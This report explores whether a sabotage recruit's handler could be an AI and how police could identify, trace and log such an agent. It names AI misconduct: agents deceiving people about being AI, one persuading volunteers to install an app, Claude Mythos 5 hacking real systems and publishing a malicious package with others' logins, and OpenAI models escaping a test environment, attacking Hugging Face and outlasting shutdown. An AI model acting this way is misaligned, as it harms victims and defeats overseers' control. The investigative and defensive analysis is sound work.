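| Someone is due to deliver a weapon or cash | Keep talking | Police can follow a person who is within reach |
| The handler is about to name a victim | Keep talking for a few hours | Police can warn the victim |
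| The handler wants a video of the attack | Usually stop | Police would have to stage one |
| Another recruit may be about to attack, and police don't know where | Usually announce | The news may scare that recruit off |
| The arrest is already in the press | Announce | The handler probably knows |

If police already suspect a recruit, they can prepare to take over the account before the arrest by getting the warrant and finding an officer who writes the recruit's language well. They can't prepare this way for a chance arrest, such as Natland's might have been if a hotel guest had seen his guns, and the handler may stop writing before a judge has read the warrant application.

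## Whether a recruit could tell that the handler was an AI

As of early December 2026, no known public record shows that an arrested operative worked for an AI handler, meaning an AI system that itself chooses, instructs and pays recruits. All the handlers whom police or journalists have identified are people. But nobody has publicly identified who is behind Privet Bot or Agent 47, and a recruit who has only exchanged text messages with such an account may be unable to tell a person from an AI.

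### Three kinds of AI involvement, and a bot

A human handler can use AI just to write or translate messages. For example, a Russian speaker might have a language model translate an order into fluent Swedish. The handler is not an AI in this case, because a person still picks the target and decides what to pay.

An AI agent can also take actions, such as sending messages or making payments. A person might tell it to get a building photographed and leave it to find a recruit, agree a price and check the pictures. The person who gave the instruction might never read the chat.

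A misaligned AI, one with aims its developers and users did not intend, could hire people without anyone having asked it to. There is no known case of one running recruits. AI agents took other harmful actions without human supervision in 2026, including hacking, according to PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026). Hacking differs from managing a paid stranger for weeks, but AI agents have already done some of that management work in legal businesses.

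The recruit could receive the same message in all three cases. A recruit who correctly sensed that software had written it would still not know whether a person had chosen the target. The arrangement can also change partway through, for example if an AI answers the first enquiries and a person takes over once a recruit seems serious.

A Telegram bot is an account run by a program that may only show menus and store the answers, so a recruit who tells police "I was talking to a bot" has told them little about whether the handler was an AI. Meduza's *FSB says Ukrainian intelligence is recruiting Russians for sabotage* (2026) reports Russian claims that Ukraine finds teenage recruits through a dating bot, and that human operatives posing as Russian police then put pressure on them. Ukraine's security service also has a bot, "Burn the FSB-man", to which people can report recruitment attempts,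 according to SSU's *‘The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor’*.

OCCRP's reporters judged from the chat alone that a real person had taken over from Privet Bot's menus. That was a reasonable conclusion in July 2024, but the same chat would be weaker evidence of a person today.

### Experiments with text

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports an experiment with 126 students and 158 online workers. In each of 1,023 rounds, one participant, the judge, exchanged messages with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a shy young person who used internet slang, the judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. Guessing would have given 50 percent, so the judges found the model more convincing than the real people. Without that persona, the figure fell to 36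 percent. The judges picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time.

Most judges made small talk, and questions about human experiences or the weather were the least helpful for spotting the AI. Judges did best when they wrote something bizarre or tried a known trick for making a model ignore its instructions. Judges who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently better at spotting the AI.

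*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that short tests of this kind are an easy version of the one Alan Turing proposed. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) offers some support for this. Participants had to tell a human group chat from one generated by a model. They were right 61 percent of the time, and longer chats seemed easier to judge. The result also means that recruits who start out in a group channel, as Dylan Earl did, can't assume that all the other members are people.

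In an experiment reported in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), volunteers texted with an AI for a week without recognizing it as one. The researchers told them they would be texting two people on WhatsApp for a study of online relationships, but one partner was an AI agent built on two commercial models and instructed to deny being an AI. Twenty-two volunteers finished the study. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46 percent did so for the AI, compared with 18 percent for the human.

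In a group of 22, that is about ten people against four. The two partners also recommended different apps with different excuses, and the human partners had only six hours of training, so the study is poor evidence that an AI would be more persuasive than an experienced recruiter. It is better evidence about whether people would suspect an AI. A few volunteers had doubts, but nearly all of them ended up believing that their partner was human. One asked whether the partner was using AI to write the answers, and accepted the reply that he was typing between work projects. Volunteers also accepted ordinary excuses when the agent made mistakes, such as forgetting a volunteer's name and introducing itself a second time.

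After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 identified it correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Another explanation is that it is much easier to tell which of two partners was an AI than to judge whether a single partner was. Detectives should be careful about asking a recruit whether the handler could have been an AI, because the question may prompt the recruit to reinterpret odd moments in the chat. The study did not test how often people who had chatted only with humans would say that one was an AI.

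### How a chat about paid work differs

The judges in Jones and Bergen's experiment knew that one of their two conversation partners was an AI, and their only task was to identify it. A recruit is usually thinking about the money and has no human conversation for comparison. A recruit who tests the handler with a bizarre message could also lose the job. These differences make an AI handler harder to notice than the AI in the experiment.

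The subject of a conversation can make an AI handler harder or easier to detect. An AI has fewer chances to make a revealing mistake in a chat about addresses and fees than in one about childhood memories. But commercial models have safeguards against helping with violent crime, which a friendly conversation doesn't set off, so an AI handler built on such a model might suddenly refuse to discuss a fire it had been planning. That refusal would be one of the clearest signs a recruit could see. It would also suggest that the handler wasn't a person using AI to write messages, since that person would see the refusal first and wouldn't send it. A recruit may never see a refusal, because some models lack effective safeguards and some tasks, such as photographing a building, sound innocent.

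The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and no known published experiment of this kind covers the strongest models of late 2026, which are probably harder to detect. The text experiments also do not show how well a model would pass for a native speaker of Russian or Ukrainian, the languages of many recruits.

### AI systems that hire people

The best-documented AI employer is Luna, an AI agent that Andon Labs put in charge of Andon Market, a San Francisco shop, in 2026. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and chose whom to hire. Felix Johnson, who answered a job advertisement on Indeed, told NBC News that he was impressed and "a little jarred" after the interview: "I mean, an AI hired me." According to Fortune (2026), the lead agent at a café that Andon Labs runs the same way posted the vacancy, screened résumés, held phone interviews and made offers.

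Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* records that Luna did not tell applicants it was an AI when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring. RetailWire quotes Luna's reasoning that mentioning AI in a job listing "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Nobody is reported to have told Luna to conceal this, whereas the WhatsApp agent was following instructions. Luna did tell applicants who asked, so it withheld the fact without falsely denying it.

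People still did a good deal behind the scenes. Andon Labs legally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay. In August 2026 Luna moved to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten its own lateness policy, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). People reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to Pandey's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) reports that Luna had also mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

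A website launched in February 2026 lets AI agents hire strangers for errands such as collecting a parcel or photographing an event. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* reports that workers receive cryptocurrency once the job is done. As in remote recruitment, the worker may never learn who wanted the errand done. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises the hiring party as a person.

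Little hiring may actually happen on RentAHuman. The site advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but a reporter who looked for work on it for two days earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). In *Rent-a-Human*, Landes counted about 70 connected AI agents early on and described a $40 parcel errand that drew 30 applicants but still went undone. Some of the "agents" posting jobs may be people.

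AI agents have also got people to turn up without paying them. In AI Village, an experiment in which several models pursue shared goals for weeks, agents raised $2,000 for charity and organised an event in San Francisco that 23 people attended, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*.

These cases show that AI agents can find, interview and instruct people for lawful work, though the agents made mistakes and had human help. The cases don't show that an agent could get someone to commit a crime or keep that person working for it afterwards.

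### Criminals and intelligence services

The best evidence that criminals use AI to manage long conversations comes from online fraud. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from Southeast Asian compounds whose workers, many of them trafficked, befriend people online and then steal their savings. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a target's messages and copied out a reply, or had the model translate and polish their own. Some compounds were testing AI-written greetings and ways for one worker to handle several chats at once.

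None of the insiders described an AI running a whole scam by itself, or even the weeks of trust-building. They said trafficked workers were still cheaper. That may change as models get cheaper, and it may not apply to a sabotage handler with paid staff. Mass recruitment looks like the easiest part to hand over to an AI, because a clumsy message does little harm. Scam managers kept the final theft for their most skilled people, and a service planning an explosion might be equally cautious.

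There is no known public report of an intelligence service letting an AI run recruits. OCCRP's *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* describes leaked plans for a chatbot that officers of Russia's FSB would have used to search media reports and internal material. The lack of reports is limited reassurance, since a service would keep such a system secret and a recruit would be unlikely to notice that the handler was an AI.

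### What a recruit might point to

Recruits might cite several things as signs of an AI, but human handlers do most of them too.

| Sign | Why it could still be a person | Why its absence doesn't rule out an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Very fast replies | Someone behind the "GRU" bot answered within three minutes | The WhatsApp agent delayed its replies |
| Available day and night | Several people can share an account | The WhatsApp agent kept to a daily routine |
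| Forgets what was agreed | A colleague may have taken over the chat | An AI can look up its records |
| Never speaks aloud | A voice could identify the handler | Some AI systems can hold spoken conversations |
| Refuses to meet | A handler in Moscow is too far away | An AI can send somebody it has hired |

Asking the handler directly is unlikely to help a recruit much. Gressel and colleagues gave three commercial models the instructions they had used for their agent, then put five questions such as "Are you a bot?" to each model 20 times. The models did not identify themselves as AI in any of the 300 attempts, so a denial is almost no evidence that a handler is human. Some other systems do disclose it, such as the AI interviewers in Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025), which identify themselves at the start. An admission is more informative than a denial, though a human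 handler could falsely claim to be an AI.

A phone call used to be a better test than text. In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 397 people listened to short recorded conversations and judged whether one speaker was human. They mistook the nine AI systems for people 7 to 31 percent of the time, depending on the system, and recognised real people 87 percent of the time in English and 70 percent in Chinese. The AI voices often lacked natural rhythm, hesitation and emotion. The last judgements date from September 2025, so newer systems may do better.

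Even with that accuracy, a recruit's suspicion would be unreliable while AI handlers are rare. If one handler in 100 were an AI and recruits judged voices as well as the English listeners did, they would correctly suspect the AI 69 to 93 percent of the time, but they would also suspect about 13 of the 99 human handlers. A recruit who thought the voice was artificial would then be right only 5 to 7 percent of the time.

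A convincing human voice is useful to investigators because it suggests that at least one person was involved. "Alexander", who was often drunk on the phone to his Latvian paymaster, was very probably a person. Video can also suggest that a person was involved, even if the face is false. Scam compounds routinely use face-swapping software to give a worker somebody else's face during brief "verification" calls.

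Meeting in person is the only one of these tests that software can't pass alone. Laken Pavan's handler drove him to a bus station, so the handler was certainly a person. But someone who only brings cash or a bag may be another recruit, hired through the same account and equally unsure who or what is running it.

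## What an arrested operative could reveal about an AI handler

Suppose that everything at Leyton happened as the court found, except that an AI agent ran the Privet Bot account, answering Dylan Earl's messages, choosing the warehouse, setting the fee and arranging the payment. Nobody has reported such a case, so everything below about an AI at Leyton is inferred from the real evidence and from recent research on AI systems.

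Earl would have seen the same messages whether or not a person was directing the agent. Somebody at Wagner may have told it to find people willing to attack Ukraine's supporters, or it may have been a misaligned AI that used Wagner's name for its own ends and got Grey Zone to advertise the account.

### The Leyton evidence, item by item

| Evidence | With a human handler | With an AI handler |
|---|---|---|
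| Earl's testimony | Two usernames | The same |
| Messages on his phone | Orders and plans, with clues to a person's language and working hours | Orders and plans, with clues to a model |
| Telegram account | A phone number and an IP address, which may lead to a home or office | The same, but the IP address may lead to a rented server |
| Wallet | Payments that police may trace to whoever funded them | The same |
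| Co-recruits | People whom police can find | The same |
| Planned targets | The next victims, and evidence of the client | The next victims, and weaker evidence of the client |

Most of what police learned from Earl concerned people and places in Britain, and they would have learned it whether a person or an AI ran the account. His phone would still have led them to Jake Reeves and Nii Mensah, and they could still have protected the restaurant and wine shop in Mayfair.

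The messages would also prove what Earl had agreed to do. According to the Central Criminal Court, he told Ashton Evans that a fire in Mayfair would earn no more than 25 percent of the fee unless the building burned down completely. His message is evidence of a planned crime even if software had set the condition.

An AI agent can hold the secret key to a wallet, so it may not need an exchange account of its own, but it still needs a source of money. If a person funded the wallet, police could look for that person as they would look for a human handler's backer.

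The targets would tell police less about the client if the handler were an AI. In the real case, the court connected Privet Bot to Wagner partly through the choice of targets. That reasoning would still be correct if Wagner had set up the AI agent. But a misaligned AI posing as Wagner would have chosen targets that Wagner might choose, so a court could name the wrong client on the same evidence. A human impostor could cause the same mistake, but would probably have a motive that detectives know how to look for, such as money or a grudge.

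### What no recruit could know

Earl could not have told police whether a person was supervising the AI. Somebody might have approved every message before the agent sent it, or nobody might have looked at the chat since the day the agent started. He could have found out which model it used only by asking it, and its answer could have been false.

Its location would have been just as hard to establish, because even an honest AI can be wrong about where it is. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, kept describing the real internet as a simulation.

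The same incident shows how little an AI's actions can reveal about its aims. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model was trying to finish a hacking exercise against a fictional company, but anyone who saw only the upload would probably have suspected a criminal trying to steal passwords. Earl likewise knew what his handler wanted done, but an AI might want a warehouse burned to help Russia, to satisfy a paying customer, or as a step towards something else.

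A recruit also can't tell how many copies of an AI are running. One person can chat with a limited number of recruits, but an operator can start the same agent many times, and each copy could have its own handle. Even a developer can lose track of which copies are running. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but found another saved version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

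### What a model provider may have recorded

Human handlers keep most of their planning in their heads, but an AI agent has to send text to a model whenever it decides something. If a company hosts the model, it can record all of that text. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a provider logs each request's input, output, time, session and customer account.

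If an AI agent had been running Privet Bot in the Leyton case, such a log could have been a second copy of the conversation. Some of Earl's replies to Privet Bot are gone, but an agent can't answer a message without passing it to the model, so the provider might still have had them. Encryption would not have prevented this, because the agent, as a participant in the chat, would have been able to read the messages.

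The log might also have included the agent's original instructions and its reasoning before it picked the warehouse. Those could show whether a person had given the order and what the agent was trying to achieve, neither of which Earl could know. This is the best argument that an AI handler would leave more detailed evidence than a human one.

Police would have to move quickly, since providers may not keep their logs for long. Earl had been in touch with Wagner's accounts for nearly ten months when he was arrested, and the earliest messages might already have been gone.

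The AI provider may sometimes notice an operation before investigators do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and reports that the company passed intelligence to the authorities where appropriate. After most arrests, though, investigators would start with the messages on the operative's phone and would not know which company to ask.

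### Identifying the model from its messages

AI models have habits of style, and other models can now recognise many of them. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave AI models a single text and asked who had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97 percent of entirely AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts.

The best detectors could also usually identify which company's model had written a text if the company was Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Three of these detectors were right about 98 percent of the time or more. For eight other developers, the best result was 35 percent. Detectors could almost never identify the exact version of a recent model. The most accurate detector did so for one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

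Some of the mistakes could send police to the wrong company. The three best detectors attributed at least 89 percent of texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. Desai and colleagues suspect that the developers trained both models on Claude's output. If a handler used either one, police might ask Anthropic for records it never had.

Those tests used stories, news articles and opinion pieces, which are much longer than most orders to a recruit. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used texts of 90 to 220 words. Its method identified the correct model family out of five 99.7 percent of the time when it had trained on the same model versions and kinds of text. Accuracy fell to 84 percent for model versions that were not in the training data, and to 74 percent when the kind of text was also new. Orders to an arsonist would be a new kind of text for any such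 system.

Rewriting a text weakens the signal further but doesn't remove it. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) correctly identified which of eight models had written a text 81 percent of the time. After another model paraphrased the text and the researchers removed formatting and punctuation, they were right 56 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing.

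Studies of chat conversations are the closest match to the evidence on a recruit's phone. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, had one AI hold ordinary conversations with agents built on six models, and identified the model 98 percent of the time from a few turns. But the program had to pick one of those six, and it had trained on all of them. If the handler's model is not on the list, a program like this will name the wrong model.

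### Did a model write the order, or decide it?

AI-written messages do not prove that the handler is an AI, because human handlers can use models to write or translate. On a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised about 97 percent of texts that were entirely AI-generated and 81 percent of those in which a model had worded a person's ideas, and it made no mistakes on human writing. Suppose, for illustration, that one handler in 100 is an AI, 30 are people who have a model write their messages, and 69 are people who write their own. At the test's rates, Claude would flag the AI handler and about 24 of the 30 people, so a flagged account would have only a 4 percent chance of belonging to an AI.

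Desai and colleagues also asked the models to judge separately who came up with a text's ideas. Fable 5.2 recognised AI ideas in 89 percent of the fully AI-generated texts, and mistook a person's ideas for an AI's in fewer than 1 percent of the texts that a model had worded. If these judgements worked equally well on a handler's messages and were independent of the earlier ones, an account flagged as AI by both would have about an 83 percent chance of belonging to an AI.

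That is probably too optimistic for real chats. A message with a postcode and a price contains almost nothing to judge, unlike an essay, whose claims and structure somebody had to think of. A positive result also wouldn't show whether a person had asked the AI to plan the attack.

### From the model to a customer's account

Even if police identified the model with certainty, all its customers would still be suspects. To find the right customer, Chocron and colleagues propose that someone with legal authority put a distinctive signal into text the agent will read, note the time, and ask the provider to search its logs for that signal within a few minutes before or after.

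The signal can be as simple as an unusual reference code. In the researchers' simulated conversations, a search found every such code when nobody was trying to hide. Because software could rewrite a message before it reaches the model, they also tested signals carried by meaning and style, such as a caller's mood combined with a topic. When the signal had five such features and the provider had to find three, the search found 96 percent of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5 percent of the others. The success rate fell to 19 percent against an opponent who knew every feature the researchers might use.

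A false-match rate of 1.5 percent is high for a busy service. If 10,000 conversations were active, about 150 innocent ones would match. A stricter version that the researchers tested found 79 percent of marked conversations and falsely matched 0.2 percent of innocent ones, or about 20 in 10,000. If the errors are independent, two separate searches at that setting would both catch the handler 62 percent of the time (0.79 × 0.79), while an innocent account active both times would match twice only four times in a million.

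Police may not need to plant anything if the recruit has already written something distinctive. Chocron and colleagues note that any long enough piece of the agent's input will work if it is unique within the period searched. Earl's boast that he could be "the best spy you have ever seen", together with the time on his phone, might have been enough if he had sent it to an AI agent and the provider still had the log. This is an inference from their method, and nobody is known to have tried it with a recruit's messages.

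An account does not by itself identify the person using it, because its registration details may be false or someone may have stolen the login. The payment firm that handled the customer's card and the cloud company that rented out the agent's server may have separate records, and police can check whether these and the account all lead to the same customer.

### Reconstructing what an AI did

Anthropic's assessment shows how much a developer can reconstruct when it has all the transcripts. In July the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents. That search had missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, and the company then found a fourth incident among them. A wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, found no further cases of similar severity.

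The transcripts recorded each action and the reasoning the model wrote before it. Researchers could also restart Mythos 5 from any point in its run of 1,881 actions, change the evidence it saw and check whether it behaved differently. Hints that it was on the real internet made it more likely to admit possible harm, but did not clearly change what it did. It abandoned its plan to upload the package by the original route only after an unmistakable statement that the target was real.

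Detectives cannot rerun a human handler's decision in this way. The researchers also questioned Mythos 5, but its answers were inconsistent. When they told it that its answer would be private, it acknowledged possible harm 27 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent otherwise. When they asked why it was continuing despite a risk it had just admitted, it withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases. Anthropic still trusts a model's written reasoning and answers more than the reruns, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But it conceded that it had relied too much on Claude's stated beliefs in July. So investigators who obtain an AI handler's transcripts should check the handler's explanations against its actions.

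These conditions were unusually favourable. Anthropic was running the tests, so it didn't have to work out which customer was responsible. It also found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they did.

The attack on Hugging Face is a better guide to what an outside victim can learn. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not identify the model that carried out the attack. OpenAI had contacted the company on 17 July as a worried customer, without realising that its own models were responsible. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face login details in their own investigation. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. The same outside account also appeared in both investigations. As with the parcels of 2024, combining two sets of evidence revealed more than either did alone.

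### Models that leave no provider records

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer's help. A thief who copied a private model could also run it that way. In both cases, the handler's requests would never reach the developer, so the developer would have no record of them to search.

| Where the model runs | Who may have the conversations | Who may know the customer |
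|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | The developer and a payment firm |
| A hosting company that offers open-weight models | The hosting company | The hosting company and a payment firm |
| A rented server that the operator controls | Probably only the operator | The cloud company and a payment firm |
| The operator's own computers | Only the operator | Possibly nobody |

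Hugging Face's response to the attack illustrates the last row. Its staff analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own infrastructure, so none of the attacker's data left the company. If an AI handler ran on a computer in Moscow, its conversations with Earl could stay equally private. Police could still seize the computer if they could find and reach it, but they would also have to find and reach a human handler there.

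Identifying the model is also least reliable for many open-weight models, which anyone can download. A developer might be able to make its model easier to recognise before releasing it. *LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized* (2026) reports a preliminary test of this with Llama 3, an open-weight model. Given a Llama text and another model's text, a detector rated the Llama text as more likely to be Llama's 59 to 78 percent of the time before the change, depending on the kind of writing, and 94 to 99 percent of the time afterwards. But even a correct identification shows police only which model someone used. It gives them no customer list, and many people may have downloaded the model.

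### Agent identifiers and customer checks

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes giving each agent an ID that holds information such as safety certificates. It also proposes a way to link the agent to a legally recognised person or company. An agent's phone calls, for example, could carry the identity of whoever controls it. If Privet Bot had been an agent linked in this way, police could have started with a legal name instead of two usernames.

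Such a system would work best for people who have nothing to hide, such as a shop whose agent starts harassing customers by mistake. Someone planning arson would leave the ID off or use another person's. To stop that, messaging apps, exchanges and phone companies would have to refuse agents without an ID. They would also have to check their human customers, since an agent could otherwise pose as a person. The proposal calls only for the ability to link an agent to a legal identity, and does not argue that everyone should have to do so.

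Checking customers' identities would help even without agent IDs. A provider that knows who is paying for a model can give police a name when they trace an account, just as a cryptocurrency exchange can when they trace a payment.

### How methods for human handlers would change

A handler's working hours would reveal much less. An AI can reply at any time, or keep to a schedule that suggests the wrong country. Interruptions might be more useful. If an account fell silent during an AI provider's outage and came back when service returned, the handler might depend on that provider. One match would be weak evidence, since many accounts are quiet at any given moment, but several would be hard to explain as chance. No investigators are publicly known to have used this method.

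Dialect would also be much less useful for identifying the handler, because a missing "the" or a regional word may only reflect the model's instructions. An AI has no old gaming account or entry in a relative's phone book that could identify it, though the person who set it up may have both.

Comparing phones would still work, and might work better. White and colleagues trained a program to judge whether two conversations came from the same agent, meaning the same model with the same hidden instructions. Given one matching and one non-matching pair, it ranked the matching pair higher 77 percent of the time. With 50 conversations for each agent, the figure rose to 94 percent. A comparison could therefore show that two recruits who knew different handles had worked for the same agent, but police would rarely have 50 phones to compare.

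The researchers also tested the program on real chats with suspected scammers, where it scored 87 percent. Some of those scammers may have been people, so the program may partly have been recognising human habits or a shared script.

Police who took over a recruit's account could test the model itself. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) distinguishes passive methods, which use whatever text is available, from active ones, in which the investigator chooses the questions. The messages already on a recruit's phone normally allow only passive methods, but an officer who writes to the handler from that phone can use both. According to *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026), an active method called LLMmap distinguished 42 model versions with over 95 percent accuracy after eight specially written exchanges.

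Strange questions from a supposed arsonist might make the agent, or a person watching it, suspicious. Ordinary conversation of the kind White and colleagues used is safer but can distinguish fewer models. An officer could also add a signal to the messages for the provider to look for. This would make a takeover much more useful against an AI handler than against a human one, who is unlikely to pass each message to a company that police can contact.

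Arresting recruits would neither capture nor deter an AI handler, but a human handler in Moscow also has little reason to fear a British prison. The difference would be bigger if police found the handler. Imprisoning a human coordinator deprives the operation of their years of experience and contacts, whereas if police get an AI agent's account closed, anyone with its instructions and records can start another copy. To prevent that, police would have to find the operator or, if there is none, every place where the AI is running.

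### Is an AI that depends on others more exposed?

An AI handler needs a phone number, money, computing power and people to act for it, and getting any of these can leave a record with someone. A human handler has similar needs but can meet some of them in person, for example by buying a SIM card with cash. On this view, an AI should be easier to trace than a human handler.

Mythos 5 provides some support. It needed an email account to upload its package, and it spent most of its run getting one. It tried many email providers, looked for a phone number to register with, and tried to use login details for payment companies and find cryptocurrency to pay for the number, all without success. It eventually found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked, and published the package after about 1,400 actions. Ordinary customer checks therefore did not stop the model, but they delayed it and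 made it contact many companies, any of which might have kept a record.

Those records might not have helped investigators, though. Some of the login details that Mythos 5 used belonged to other people. OpenAI's agents stored material in an account that belonged to another company's customer, so an investigator who started with that account would first have suspected the customer. If an AI hired someone to open accounts for it, police who traced those accounts would find another recruit who knew only a handle.

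An AI handler's exposure would depend mostly on who was helping it. A misaligned AI that had escaped its developer's control would have to find money and computing power by itself, and the developer might have transcripts from before the escape. A Russian intelligence service could give its AI a phone number, a wallet and a computer in the service's own building, and the AI would then leave no more records outside Russia than a human officer does.

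States do not always take that much care. Chocron and colleagues cite a case in which a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to spy on roughly 30 targets, even though Anthropic, an American company, could record what the group did. A sabotage handler's employer may also be tempted to use an American company's model because it is convenient and more capable.

Even then, Earl would have known only two usernames. The operator's name would have come from a company he had never heard of. To search its records, the company would have needed the exact words and times of the messages on his phone.
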